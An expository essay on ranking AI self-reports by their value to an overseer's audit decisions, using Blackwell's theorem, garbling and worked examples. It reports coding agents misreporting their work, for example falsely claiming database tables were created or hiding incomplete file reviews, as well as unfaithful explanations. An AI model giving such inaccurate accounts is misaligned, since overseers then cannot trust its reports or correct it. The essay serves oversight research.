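# Ranking AI self-reports by their value for an overseer's decisions

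## Self-reports as signals for a decision

An AI self-report is a statement by an AI system about its own conduct, knowledge, confidence or reasons. A coding agent (an AI system that edits files and runs commands on its own) makes one when it finishes a job and writes that all tests pass, as does a chatbot when it says its answer has a 70% chance of being right. The overseer is the person or program that reads the report and must then choose an action, such as a programmer who can merge a change or send it back, or an automated monitor that can stop a run.

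Overseers often have little to go on besides an agent's self-report. Developers give an agent a task, then use its summary of the work to decide what needs a closer look. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 such summaries from real programming sessions against the record of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In one session, an agent reported that its change would create some missing database tables. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's new routine discarded every database command it should have run.

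Accuracy is a poor guide to how much a report helps an overseer decide what to do, although the natural way to compare agents is to score their reports for accuracy and prefer the agent with the higher score. A summary can be wrong about a detail that affects no decision and still be right about the one fact that matters. It can also be right nearly always and give its reader no useful information, as weather forecasters found in the 1880s.

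### Admissions, uncertainty statements and explanations

An admission concedes a fault. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes one of the simplest examples, a training set in which a model answers a factual question, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the model, if it was wrong, replies: "No, my previous response was false." Each of the 385 questions appears twice, once with a wrong answer and once with a right one, so the model also sees cases where it has nothing to admit. Those cases matter because a model that confesses every time is no more informative than one that never confesses.

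An uncertainty statement assigns a probability to a claim. For example, an agent might write that there is a 20% chance it broke one of the user's instructions.

Explanations give reasons for what the system did. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a traffic dilemma in which staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model stayed on course and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, the model swerved into the men. Anyone who had believed the explanation would have predicted that it would stay on course again. Explanations are especially likely to cause this kind of mistake because, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, they can be fluent and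 persuasive without capturing the computation that led to the output.

Each of these is a piece of text that appears more often in some circumstances than in others, and an overseer can use that difference. They have this in common even though they look very different and researchers tend to measure them with different tools.

### Correct, calibrated, honest, useful

People who call a self-report "good" may have any of four properties in mind.

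A report is correct if it matches the facts. Raw accuracy is the share of cases in which the report, taken at face value, agrees with what happened. A system is calibrated if the probabilities it states match how often violations occur, so that, for example, violations turn up in a fifth of the cases where it states 20%. A report is honest if it matches what the system believes, and useful if it leads its reader to better decisions than the reader would have made without it.

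Meteorologists made much the same distinctions decades ago. In a 1993 essay on what makes a forecast good, Allan Murphy separated consistency (the forecast matches the forecaster's own judgment), quality (it matches the weather) and value (it benefits people who use it to make decisions). He also warned that value need not rise steadily with quality. *Forecast verification*, an online guide by meteorologists, gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality and next to no value. Its other example is a computer model that predicts thunderstorms in the right region but in the wrong spots. The model does badly on most standard measures but may be very valuable to a forecaster who has to warn the public.

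Honesty is hard to assess because the record does not show belief. Brooks and Doswell (1996), who compared weather forecasts in detail, wrote that they could say nothing about consistency, the match between a forecast and what the forecaster believed. Researchers have tried to measure honesty in AI systems. The MASK test elicits a model's belief under neutral conditions, then pressures the model to lie and checks for a contradiction. It has more than 1,500 examples, according to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025). In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that many supposed tests of honesty actually measure accuracy. In their results, larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

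Honesty and correctness are separate properties of a self-report in practice as well as in theory. An agent that misread its own log can honestly report something false, while an agent that wrongly believes it broke a rule is dishonest if it denies this, even though the denial is true. Usefulness is harder to assess because it also depends on the reader's choices, and explaining how takes a little formalism.

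### An overseer who must audit or release

Suppose a coding agent delivers finished work, and the overseer can either audit the run or release the work as it is. The agent has broken an instruction in 20% of runs, and an audit always finds the violation in time to prevent the harm. Let the loss be 1 for releasing a run that contains a violation, 0 for releasing a clean run, and c for each audit. For now, let c = 0.08, so one missed violation is as bad as 12.5 audits.

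In decision theory, the state is the fact, unknown to the overseer, that determines which action is best. Here it is whether the run contains a violation. The prior is the probability of a violation before any report arrives, which is 0.2. The decision problem consists of the possible actions, the states and the loss from each action in each state.

If the probability of a violation is q, releasing the work has an expected loss of q and auditing it has a loss of c, so the best policy is to audit when q exceeds c. Without a report, q is 0.2 in every run. Since c is 0.08, the overseer audits every run, for a loss of 0.08 each.

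Suppose the agent now reports on itself, with either "violation" or "no violation". The hit rate is how often the agent reports "violation" when there was one, and the false-alarm rate is how often it reports "violation" when there was none. Report D comes from an agent with a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30. In 1,000 runs, the overseer would see the following.

| | 200 runs with a violation | 800 clean runs | All runs |
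|---|---|---|---|
| Report reads "violation" | 190 | 240 | 430 |
| Report reads "no violation" | 10 | 560 | 570 |

What should the overseer believe after reading "violation"? Of the 430 runs with that report, 190 contain one, so the probability has gone from 20% to 190/430, about 44%. After "no violation" it is 10/570, or about 1.8%. This is Bayes' rule, done by counting. In symbols, with prior p, hit rate h and false-alarm rate f:

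P(violation, given the report "violation") = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

Another way to write the rule is with odds. The prior odds of a violation are 1 to 4. A report of "violation" multiplies them by h/f, which for report D is a little over 3. A report of "no violation" multiplies them by (1 − h)/(1 − f), which is about one fourteenth. These two multipliers contain everything the overseer can learn from the report, and calculating either one requires both rates.

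Published evaluations do not always report both the hit rate (h) and the false-alarm rate (f). In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents sets of files to review and checked the logs to see whether any text from each file had reached the agent. Of the runs that missed at least one file, only 19.6% disclosed the gap. If the state is "the review was incomplete", 19.6% is the hit rate. The false-alarm rate would be the share of complete reviews that the agent described as incomplete. It can't be calculated from the published categories, because they put every complete run in one class, whatever the agent wrote about it. The value of an admission depends heavily on this missing rate. An admission would prove that the review was incomplete if agents never described a complete review that way, but it would be no evidence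 at all if they did so 19.6% of the time, because h/f would then be 1.

There is some evidence that an overseer can mostly believe an agent that admits partial completion or failure. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with the records of their work. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the record, and all nine reports that did conflict with it claimed completion. These 30 reports are a small sample, but they suggest that an overseer has more reason to doubt reports that admit no shortfall.

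### What a report is worth

The value of a report is the fall in expected loss when the overseer makes the best use of it, compared with having no report. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the general definition: take the lowest expected loss that any single fixed action can achieve, and subtract the lowest expected loss that any rule for acting on the signal can achieve. For the audit problem this becomes

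value = min(c, p) − [the average, over the reports that may arrive, of min(c, q)]

where q is the probability of a violation after the report.

When Report D is "violation", q is 0.44, so the overseer audits. This happens in 43% of runs, for an average loss of 0.43 × 0.08 = 0.0344 per run. When the report is "no violation", q is about 0.018, so the overseer releases the work and misses 10 violations per 1,000 runs, which adds a loss of 0.01 per run. The total loss is 0.0444 per run, compared with 0.08 with no report, so Report D is worth about 0.036 per run.

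With a perfect report, the overseer would audit only the 20% of runs with a violation, for an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.016. The most any report can be worth in this problem is therefore 0.064.

Here is report D beside three other agents, each with a fixed habit of reporting.

| What the agent reports | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Raw accuracy | Loss per run | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
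| "No violation" every time | 0 | 0 | 80% | 0.080 | 0 |
| "20% likely" every time | – | – | – | 0.080 | 0 |
| Report D | 0.95 | 0.30 | 75% | 0.044 | 0.036 |
| The opposite of the truth | 0 | 1 | 0% | 0.016 | 0.064 |

The agent that always reports "no violation" is right in 80% of runs because 80% of runs are clean. It is more accurate than report D, but its reports have no value to the overseer, who knows in advance what they will say. The probability of a violation stays at 0.2 after each report, so the overseer keeps auditing every run. The agent might be sincere, if it cannot tell when it has broken an instruction, but that would not make its reports more useful.

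American weather forecasters made this mistake in 1884. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes how J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 experimental tornado forecasts, 96.6% of them correct. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who predicted "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. Yet Finley's forecasts were informative. Tornadoes followed 28 of the 100 forecasts of a tornado and only 23 of the 2,703 forecasts of none, so a warning raised the chance of a tornado from under 2% to 28%. Someone who could easily take shelter could have used that warning, whereas a constant forecast of "no tornado" would have been useless to them.

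The agent that always writes "20% likely" is perfectly calibrated, because violations turn up in 20% of runs. Its report is also worth nothing, since it only repeats the prior. DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, calls an adviser well calibrated if you would adopt the adviser's probability as your own. Well-calibrated advisers range from what he calls the perfect forecaster, who states only 0 or 1 and is always right, to the useless forecaster, who repeats your own prior. An overseer therefore cannot distinguish the two by calibration alone.

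A long, detailed report can have the same defect. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 real developer sessions and found that a reader working from an agent's report alone recovered roughly a fifth of the log of its actions. That share did not depend on whether a human later had to correct the session, so how much of the work a report covers does not help a developer tell which sessions need correcting. The developer may still learn a good deal from the report's content, since the recovered fifth may well include the information that matters for that decision.

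One of the four agents always reports the opposite of the truth, so its accuracy is zero. But a reader who knows this can reverse every report and recover the state exactly, so the agent has the full value of 0.064, the same as a perfectly truthful agent and more than report D. Two measures proposed during the Finley affair score this kind of reporter in opposite ways. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed scoring forecasts by the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which gives an always-wrong forecaster the worst possible score, −1. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle proposed a measure built on a square, which removes the sign and gives the same forecaster full marks. Doolittle's result looks absurd as a measure of how good the forecaster is, but it is correct as a measure of how much an informed reader can extract from the forecasts.

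That claim depends on the overseer being informed. Suppose the overseer takes the always-wrong agent at its word. The overseer then audits every clean run, which adds 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064 to the expected loss per run, and releases every violation, which adds 0.2. The total is 0.264 per run, more than three times the loss with no report. Value as defined above can never be negative, because a reader can always ignore the report, but the definition assumes that the reader knows the two rates and acts on them. Amin and colleagues make the general point that the value of a signal is an upper bound on what a reader who uses it imperfectly will gain. The definition also assumes that the agent keeps to its habit, which is a strong assumption about an agent that lies, even one that has lied consistently.

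### Ranking without knowing the decision

The idea that reports should be judged by their effect on decisions is old. Peirce's 1884 note included a formula for the average profit per prediction. In 1890 Nichols, another contributor to the debate, argued that the government weather service should be judged by its value to the community, and compared with what people could already tell from experience and the look of the sky. In the audit problem, the prior serves as that baseline.

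DeGroot put the case most bluntly, in a paper addressed partly to builders of expert systems, the AI advisers of the time. Putting numbers on uncertainty, he wrote, is "a sterile exercise unless that assessment is to be used to make decisions". He then argued that only the Bayesian approach, which represents all uncertainty by probabilities, gives a coherent method for making those decisions. This second claim is controversial, but little in the audit problem depends on it, because the prior and both rates are given. The first claim is the one that matters for self-reports. People mostly consult records and hold others to account to make decisions that have losses of their own, such as which model to retrain or which vendor to drop, though a truthful account of what an agent did may also be worth having for its own sake, for the record or for accountability.

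If a report has value only in a decision, its value changes with the decision, which is awkward for evaluators. If the audit cost falls to c = 0.01, for example, even the 1.8% chance of a violation after "no violation" justifies an audit, so the overseer audits every run whatever the agent writes. If the cost rises to c = 0.5, even the 44% chance after "violation" is too low to justify an audit, so the overseer releases every run. Report D has no value in either case and helps only an overseer whose audit cost is between about 0.018 and 0.44.

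The people who test AI systems rarely know that number. They publish one score for a model that thousands of overseers will use, some to guard a payments system and others for a hobby project. These overseers' audit costs differ by orders of magnitude, and their possible actions may go well beyond audit or release, so a score tuned to one overseer may mislead another. Testers would like to establish that one agent's reports are at least as valuable as another's for every overseer, whatever the actions and losses. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when such a ranking exists for experiments in general, which raises the question of whether self-reports can be ranked in the same way.

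## Testing whether one report can replace another

No overseer should prefer a degraded copy of a report to the original, whatever the decision, because anyone who has the original can make the copy. Blackwell's theorem shows that the converse also holds. If one report is at least as valuable as another for every overseer and every decision, then someone who has the first can imitate the second by adding noise or dropping detail.

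Suppose a second coding agent admits 80% of its violations and wrongly reports a violation in 10% of clean runs. We call its report A. Before the overseer sees the agent's messages, a summariser shortens them and randomly changes one in four reports of "violation" to "no violation", whether or not the report is true. This cuts both rates by a quarter, the hit rate to 0.60 and the false-alarm rate to 0.075. The counts below are for 1,000 runs, 20% of which contain violations.

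| | 200 runs with a violation | 800 clean runs | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report A: "violation" | 160 | 80 | 66.7% |
| Report A: "no violation" | 40 | 720 | 5.3% |
| Filtered copy: "violation" | 120 | 60 | 66.7% |
| Filtered copy: "no violation" | 80 | 740 | 9.8% |

The filter hides 40 true admissions but also removes 20 false alarms, so raw accuracy falls only from 88% to 86%. At an audit cost of c = 0.08, however, the report's value falls from about 0.021 per run to zero. With report A, the overseer audits 240 runs and misses 40 violations, for a loss of 0.0192 + 0.04 = 0.0592 per run, compared with 0.08 for auditing every run. With the filtered copy, the probability of a violation after "no violation" is 9.8%, which is above 8%, so the overseer has to audit every run, just as it would with no report.

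### Garbling

An overseer who has report A can produce the filtered copy without knowing anything else about the run. Whenever the report is "violation", the overseer tosses two coins and writes "no violation" instead if both land heads. Statisticians call the result a garbling of report A. The procedure can be written as a small table, usually called M, with a row for each original report and a column for each new one.

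| Original report | Becomes "violation" | Becomes "no violation" |
|---|---|---|
| "violation" | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| "no violation" | 0 | 1 |

The entries are probabilities, so none is negative and each row sums to 1. A report channel is a table of the same kind, with a row for each state and a column for each report. Let P be the original channel, so that P_ij is the probability of report j in state i, and let Q be the new one. Then

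Q_ik = Σ_j P_ij M_jk, or in matrix form, Q = PM

This gives the filtered copy a hit rate of 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.075, as before.

A report can be garbled even when no one means to hide anything. A numerical example in the QuantEcon lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* can be applied to an agent with three possible reports. In runs with a violation, the agent reports "violation", "unsure" and "no violation" with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and in clean runs with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Suppose the agent must instead answer yes or no on a form, and it settles the unsure cases with a coin flip. The hit rate is then 0.75 and the false-alarm rate 0.25. In the audit problem, the three-way report is worth 0.020 and the forced answer only 0.002.

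The forced answer cannot be converted back into the three-way report. The lecture's program searched for a matrix that would do this, and the best one left an error of 0.144, compared with practically zero in the other direction. The conversion fails because garbling can only pull beliefs toward the prior. When 20% of runs contain violations, a "violation" in the three-way report raises the probability of one to 60%, while the forced answer never raises it above 43%, and adding randomness to the forced answer cannot raise it further.

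### Three equivalent conditions

Let P and Q be two report channels about the same states. Blackwell's theorem is that these three conditions are equivalent:

1. Value: for every set of actions, every table of losses and every prior, the best use of P has an expected loss no higher than the best use of Q.
2. Garbling: Q = PM for some matrix M with no negative entries and with rows that sum to 1.
3. Spread: the beliefs that P produces are a mean-preserving spread of the beliefs that Q produces.

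The spread condition involves a mean-preserving spread, which splits one belief into several whose weighted average equals the original. For example, "no violation" in the filtered copy covers 820 runs, with a 9.8% chance of a violation. In Report A, 60 of these runs were admissions, with a 66.7% chance of a violation, and the other 760 had a 5.3% chance. The weighted average of these two chances is still 9.8%.

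When the conditions hold, P is above Q in the Blackwell order, or "P dominates Q" for short. The value condition came first, from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved that the garbling condition implies the value condition for any number of states, and that the converse holds for two states. He left the converse open for three or more. Sherman and Stein then proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without that restriction.

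The theorem is useful because the value condition covers infinitely many decision problems, so nobody can check it directly, whereas the garbling condition is a finite list of equations. A weaker order would rank more pairs of reports, but Yang and Yang (2026) proved in *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* that, for people who update by Bayes' rule, no weaker order can be described in terms of both value and added information.

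### Why the conditions are equivalent

Start with the easy direction, from garbling to value. Suppose Q = PM, and take any rule d for acting on Q, where d(k) is the action after report k. An overseer who has P can imitate it. On seeing report j, they draw a pretend report k with probability M_jk and take the action d(k). In state i, the probability of drawing k is

Σ_j P_ij M_jk = Q_ik

which is the probability of a real report k from Q. The expected loss in state i is therefore Σ_k Q_ik L(i, d(k)), where L(i, a) is the loss from action a in state i. That is exactly what the reader of Q gets. The two losses agree in every state, so they agree on average under every prior. The imitation is only one way to use P, and the best way is at least as good. This completes the proof.

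An overseer with report A has no reason to discard a quarter of the admissions. The imitation only sets a minimum for what they can achieve.

For the converse, suppose that no M works. Collect every channel PM that anyone could make from P. This set is convex, because choosing at random between two recipes for garbling is itself a recipe. It is also closed and bounded, and Q lies outside it. Border (2016), in *Separating Hyperplane Theorems*, states the geometric fact needed here: a flat boundary (a hyperplane) separates any two convex sets that do not meet, with a gap, if one is closed and the other is closed and bounded. In numbers, there are weights w_ik such that

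Σ w_ik Q_ik < Σ w_ik (PM)_ik for every M

The weights can be used as losses in a decision problem where the overseer has one action for each report in Q, action k in state i gives loss w_ik, and all states are equally likely. Up to a constant factor, the left side is the expected loss of someone who reads Q and takes action k after report k. The right side covers every strategy available to a reader of P, because a rule for turning P's reports into actions is itself a matrix M. So the reader of Q does strictly better in this decision problem, and P fails the value condition.

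Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, proves the same step with a two-player game. The first player picks losses to make P perform badly, and the second picks a garbling of P to counter them. If the first player can't win, the second player's garbling must reproduce Q exactly.

If Q is a garbling of P, the belief after a report from Q is the average of the beliefs after the reports from P that could have led to it, so the beliefs after P are a spread of the beliefs after Q. Splitting a belief into several with the same average cannot raise the expected loss, because the lowest expected loss at a given belief is a concave function of that belief, like min(c, q) in the audit problem.

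### When a summary is as good as the log

Blackwell called P sufficient for Q when Q is a garbling of P. He took the word from R. A. Fisher, whom Savage (1976) credits with introducing or emphasising the concept. In Fisher's sense, a summary of some data is sufficient if, once you know the summary, the remaining details have the same probability in every state, so you learn nothing more about the state from them.

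Suppose an agent's log records three automated checks. Each check fails independently of the others, in half of the runs with a violation and in 10% of the clean runs. A log in which only the first check failed has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 if there was a violation and 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 if there was none. These probabilities are the same if only the second check failed, or only the third. So the agent can just report "one check failed". From that report, an overseer could pick one of the three checks at random and write a fake log in which only that check failed. The fake logs would have the same statistics as the real ones, whether or not there was a violation.

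Any summary is a garbling of its log. A summary is sufficient if the log is also a garbling of the summary, which makes the summary as good as the log for every decision the overseer faces about this state. In *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, Parmigiani (2012) counts the 1947 result that summarising data this way is rational as one of Blackwell's three cornerstones.

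The count of failed checks is no longer sufficient if the checks differ. If one check looks for leaked passwords and almost never fails in a clean run, it matters a great deal which check failed. In general, a summary can merge two logs without loss when both multiply the odds of a violation by the same amount. The probability of a violation, correctly computed from the log, can therefore replace the whole log. Blackwell's 1951 paper uses this method throughout, replacing each experiment with a "standard experiment" whose outcome is the list of probabilities of the states. Here the states are only whether or not a violation occurred, so an overseer who also needs to know which instruction the agent broke needs a longer report.

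### Two states: compare the curves

When there are only two states, an overseer can test for dominance on a graph with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis. Each rule for deciding when to audit is a point on the graph. Never auditing is (0, 0), always auditing is (1, 1), and auditing whenever report A is "violation" is (0.10, 0.80). An overseer who chooses between two rules at random can reach any point on the straight line between those rules' points. Report A's curve therefore runs from (0, 0) to (0.10, 0.80) and on to (1, 1).

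The same recipe works for any number of possible reports:

1. For each report, divide its frequency in runs with a violation by its frequency in clean runs.
2. Sort the reports from the highest ratio to the lowest.
3. Start at (0, 0). For each report in turn, go right by its frequency in clean runs and up by its frequency in runs with a violation, and mark the corner.
4. P dominates Q if every corner of Q's curve is on or below P's curve.

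Sorting by ratio also takes care of an agent that always reports the opposite of the truth, since its "no violation" comes first.

The filtered copy has its corner at (0.075, 0.60), three quarters of the way along the line from (0, 0) to report A's corner, so report A dominates it. The copy does not dominate report A, because at a false-alarm rate of 0.10 the copy's hit rate is 0.61, compared with 0.80 for report A. Neither report A nor report D dominates the other, because their curves cross.

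In hypothesis testing, a false alarm is a type I error and a missed violation is a type II error. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020) state the condition in these terms in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*: for every test based on Q, there is a test based on P that does at least as well on both errors.

If each channel has only two possible reports, an overseer can compare the channels without a graph, using a shortcut from Blackwell's 1951 paper. P dominates Q if P's lower probability of a violation is at least as low as Q's and its higher probability is at least as high. Report A's probabilities are 5.3% and 66.7%, and the filtered copy's are 9.8% and 66.7%, so report A dominates the copy.

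*Notes on Blackwell Dominance with Only Two States of the World* (Börgers, 2023) shows why a graph of audit-or-release rules can settle whether one report can replace another, even for an overseer with ten options. Suppose the overseer can release the work, spot-check it or audit it in full. As the probability of a violation rises, the best action changes from releasing to spot-checking and then to a full audit, so the choice amounts to two yes-or-no questions, each with its own threshold. A report's value in the whole problem is the sum of its values in these two smaller problems, each of which is, after rescaling, the audit problem at some cost c. An evaluator who has compared two reports at every audit cost between 0 and 1 has therefore compared them for every decision that depends only on whether there was a violation.

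Börgers also shows that the test needs to check only a finite number of costs, those equal to one of the probabilities that P produces. For report A, these are 0.053 and 0.667. The filtered copy ties with report A at both costs and never beats it between them.

The spread test also works on real data. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) applied it to people's estimates of how likely a cell was to be a blast (an immature blood cell). People made some of these estimates after seeing AI output. The researchers recalibrated the estimates before comparing their spread, which is essential because people who exaggerate their confidence give widely spread estimates without knowing any more. Between the first and third phases of the experiment, the estimates became slightly more informative in all three groups, but the AI output was far more informative than the estimates from either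 phase.

### More states: solve for M

With three or more states, the evaluator can look for M directly. The unknowns are the entries of M, and the conditions are all linear:

Σ_j P_ij M_jk = Q_ik for every state i and every report k in Q

Σ_k M_jk = 1 for every report j in P

M_jk ≥ 0 for every j and k

Standard software can solve this linear programme or prove that it has no solution. If there is a solution, M is a recipe that anyone can check by multiplication. If there is none, the weights from the separating boundary describe a decision in which Q is better.

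The test is quicker when P has as many reports as states and its matrix has an inverse. *Convex Stochastic Dominance in Bayesian Localization, Filtering and Controlled Sensing POMDPs* (2019) notes that the only candidate is then M = P⁻¹Q, so it is enough to compute M and look for negative entries. When the filtered copy is tested as a replacement for report A, the candidate turns "violation" into "violation" with probability 4/3 and into "no violation" with probability −1/3. The negative entry rules out the replacement, since the overseer would have to turn each admission they receive into one and a third to restore the missing ones. Liu (2026), in *Blackwell Boundaries*, gives a geometric version in which each report is a point whose coordinates are likelihood ratios. With three states, P's three reports are the corners of a triangle, and P dominates Q if all of Q's reports fall inside it.

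Drawing a curve for each pair of states instead of solving the linear programme can give the wrong answer, as an example in Blackwell's 1951 paper shows. Suppose a run can be clean or contain a minor or a serious violation. A sharp agent reports "violation" in none of the clean runs, half of the minor cases and all of the serious ones. A vague agent does so in 40%, 50% and 70% of them. The sharp agent's curve is on or above the vague agent's for every pair of states, yet its report does not dominate the vague agent's. To match the vague agent in clean runs, a garbling has to turn "no violation" into "violation" 40% of the time, and to match it in serious cases, it has to keep 70% of the "violation" reports. Because the sharp agent reports "violation" in half of the minor cases, this garbling produces "violation" in 55% of them, the average of 40% and 70%, but the vague agent's rate is 50%.

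So the vague agent must be more useful for at least one decision. Suppose the three states are equally likely and the overseer can send a run to a junior reviewer, which gains 1 if the violation is minor and loses 0.5 if the run is clean or the violation is serious. With the sharp agent, the expected gain is zero after either report. With the vague agent, sending the run after "no violation" has an expected gain of (0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.3)/3, or about 0.017 per run. The advantage is tiny and the problem is contrived, but it means the sharp agent can't be ranked above the vague one for every decision. With three or more states, this kind of ranking is very hard to satisfy, and in Blackwell's example an arbitrarily small change in the rates can make it fail.

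That is a practical difficulty, since measured rates are only estimates and an exact M will rarely exist. An evaluator can instead measure how close a garbling of P can get to Q. The Le Cam deficiency is the smallest ε for which some garbling of P gives every set of reports a probability within ε of its probability under Q, in every state. Finding it is again a linear programme. *Complementary Information Sources* (Wang, 2026) proves a result for sets of sources. For a single pair, it implies that the deficiency is also the most that any decision maker can lose by having P instead of Q, if payoffs run from 0 to 1. For an overseer who has the filtered copy instead of report A, this maximum is about 0.13. In the audit problem at c = 0.08, the overseer loses 0.021. The loss is largest for an overseer who thinks a violation is about 70% likely and minds both kinds of error equally.

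### Replacing a report is not the same as ignoring it

If report A dominates report B, an overseer who can have only one should take A. If they can have both, B may still be useful. The order depends only on how often each report occurs in each state. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) points out that those frequencies do not determine how the two reports occur together.

The filtered copy adds nothing for an overseer who has already read report A, because it differs from A only through random coin tosses. Suppose instead that a second agent reviews the same run, with the same rates as the filtered copy (0.60 and 0.075), and makes its mistakes independently of the first agent. If both agents report "no violation", the probability of a violation falls to 2.3%, compared with 5.3% after report A alone. Releasing only the runs that both agents clear raises the value from 0.021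 with report A alone to 0.039 with both reports, even though the second agent's report has no value by itself.

Adding independent evidence preserves the ranking. Blackwell proved in 1951 that if P dominates Q, then P plus further evidence dominates Q plus the same evidence, provided that the evidence is independent of both reports given the state. He also proved that several independent reports from P dominate the same number from Q. An overseer with a separate monitor can therefore keep the ranking, as long as the monitor's mistakes are independent of the agent's.

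### Destroying information can raise accuracy

Take report D and apply the crudest possible garbling, which replaces every report with "no violation":

| Original report | Becomes "violation" | Becomes "no violation" |
|---|---|---|
| "violation" | 0 | 1 |
| "no violation" | 0 | 1 |

The result is the agent that always reports "no violation". Accuracy rises from 75% to 80%, but the value falls from 0.036 to zero. No overseer, in any decision problem, could gain from this change. A developer who chose between the two agents by accuracy would still pick this one, and a training process that rewarded accuracy alone would push an agent toward the same behavior.

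A measure respects the Blackwell order if garbling a report never raises its score. The value of a report in any fixed decision problem is such a measure, provided that the overseer makes the best use of each report. Raw accuracy is not, because it scores each report at face value. It counts the 240 false alarms in report D as errors, even though the overseer knows how to discount them.

### Why the prior does not matter

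The equation Q = PM includes the probabilities of reports in each state, but not how common the states are. So if one report dominates another when violations occur in 20% of runs, it still does when they occur in 2%.

The value condition does not depend on the prior, even though value itself does, because the prior and the losses enter the expected loss only as a product, p_i × L(i, a). For this reason, de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2026) fold the prior into the payoffs in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*. An overseer with a prior p faces the same choices as one with a prior p′ whose losses in each state i are multiplied by p_i/p′_i. Checking every table of losses at p′ therefore covers all other priors. The only requirement is that p′ gives every state some probability, because otherwise the factor would involve dividing by zero. For example, if an evaluator's prior ruled out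 serious violations, two reports that differed only in serious cases would look identical.

*A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* (2017) fixes the set of actions as well as the prior, and lets only the decision maker's utilities vary.

Raw accuracy is not stable in this way. Here are report A and its filtered copy at two violation rates, with c = 0.08 in both cases.

| | Accuracy, violations in 20% of runs | Accuracy, violations in 2% of runs | Value, violations in 20% of runs | Value, violations in 2% of runs |
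|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | 88.0% | 89.8% | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| Filtered copy | 86.0% | 91.9% | 0 | 0.005 |

When violations are rare, dropping a quarter of the admissions makes the report more accurate, because most of the dropped admissions are false alarms. The accuracy ranking reverses when fewer than one in nine runs have a violation. The reports' values also change, but report A remains the more valuable one.

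Evaluators often have to fill a test set with violations because real ones are too rare to study. A dominance result from a test set that is half violations still holds in deployment, where violations might occur once in a thousand runs. This assumes that the agent has the same hit and false-alarm rates in both places. If it admits a smaller share of its violations in deployment, its reports are a different channel, and the evaluator has to measure them again.

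The overseer still needs a prior to act on a report, but can sometimes infer one from the reports. If "violation" turns up in 24% of a long series of runs from the agent behind report A, then 0.80p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.24, which gives p = 0.2. *Blackwell without Priors* (2025) studies decision makers who consider every prior that fits the observed frequencies and prepare for the worst one. Only one prior fits if the channel's matrix has full rank, as it does for report A. When there are fewer possible reports than states, several priors can fit, and the overseer cannot tell from the frequencies alone how common each kind of violation is.

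## When neither report is better for every decision

An evaluator who tests two reports for dominance may find that neither can replace the other. Suppose a third coding agent, more guarded than the one behind report A, admits only half of its violations but wrongly reports one in just 1% of clean runs. We call its report B. In 1,000 runs, 200 of them with a violation, the overseer sees 108 reports of a violation, 100 of them true. A report of "violation" therefore raises the probability that a run contains one from 20% to 92.6%. The other 892 runs still contain 100 violations, a rate of 11.2%.

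The more valuable report depends on the audit cost.

| Audit cost c | Value of report A | Value of report B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.021 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.112 | 0.078 |
| 0.50 | 0.040 | 0.046 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.014 |

At c = 0.08, report B is useless because even the 11.2% risk after "no violation" justifies an audit. Report A is useless at c = 0.8, where the 66.7% risk after "violation" is too low to justify one. A value of c that high is unusual but possible, for example when an audit takes an expert a day and the bug it might catch would take little more than a day to fix.

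### The break-even audit cost

An overseer who switches from report B to report A catches 60 more violations per 1,000 runs (160 instead of 100) and pays for 132 more audits (240 instead of 108). The switch is worthwhile if 132c is less than 60. In terms of expected loss per run, for an overseer who audits after "violation" and releases after "no violation":

loss with A = 0.04 + 0.24c

loss with B = 0.10 + 0.108c

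The two reports have equal value at a cost of c = 0.06/0.132 = 5/11, or about 0.455. Report A is worth more at costs between 0.053 and 0.455, and report B is worth more between 0.455 and 0.926. Neither report has any value at costs below 0.053 or above 0.926.

On the graph of hit rate against false-alarm rate, report A's curve has its corner at (0.10, 0.80) and report B's at (0.01, 0.50). Report B's curve is higher when false alarms are very rare, and report A's is higher from a false-alarm rate of about 0.066 onward. The slope of the straight line between the two corners gives the break-even cost. The point where the curves cross does not, because no overseer would choose to operate there. An overseer is indifferent between two rules when the slope of the line joining them is c(1 − p)/((1 − c)p), which is 4c/(1 − c) when p = 0.2. The line between the corners has slope 0.30/0.09, or 10/3,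 so c is again 5/11.

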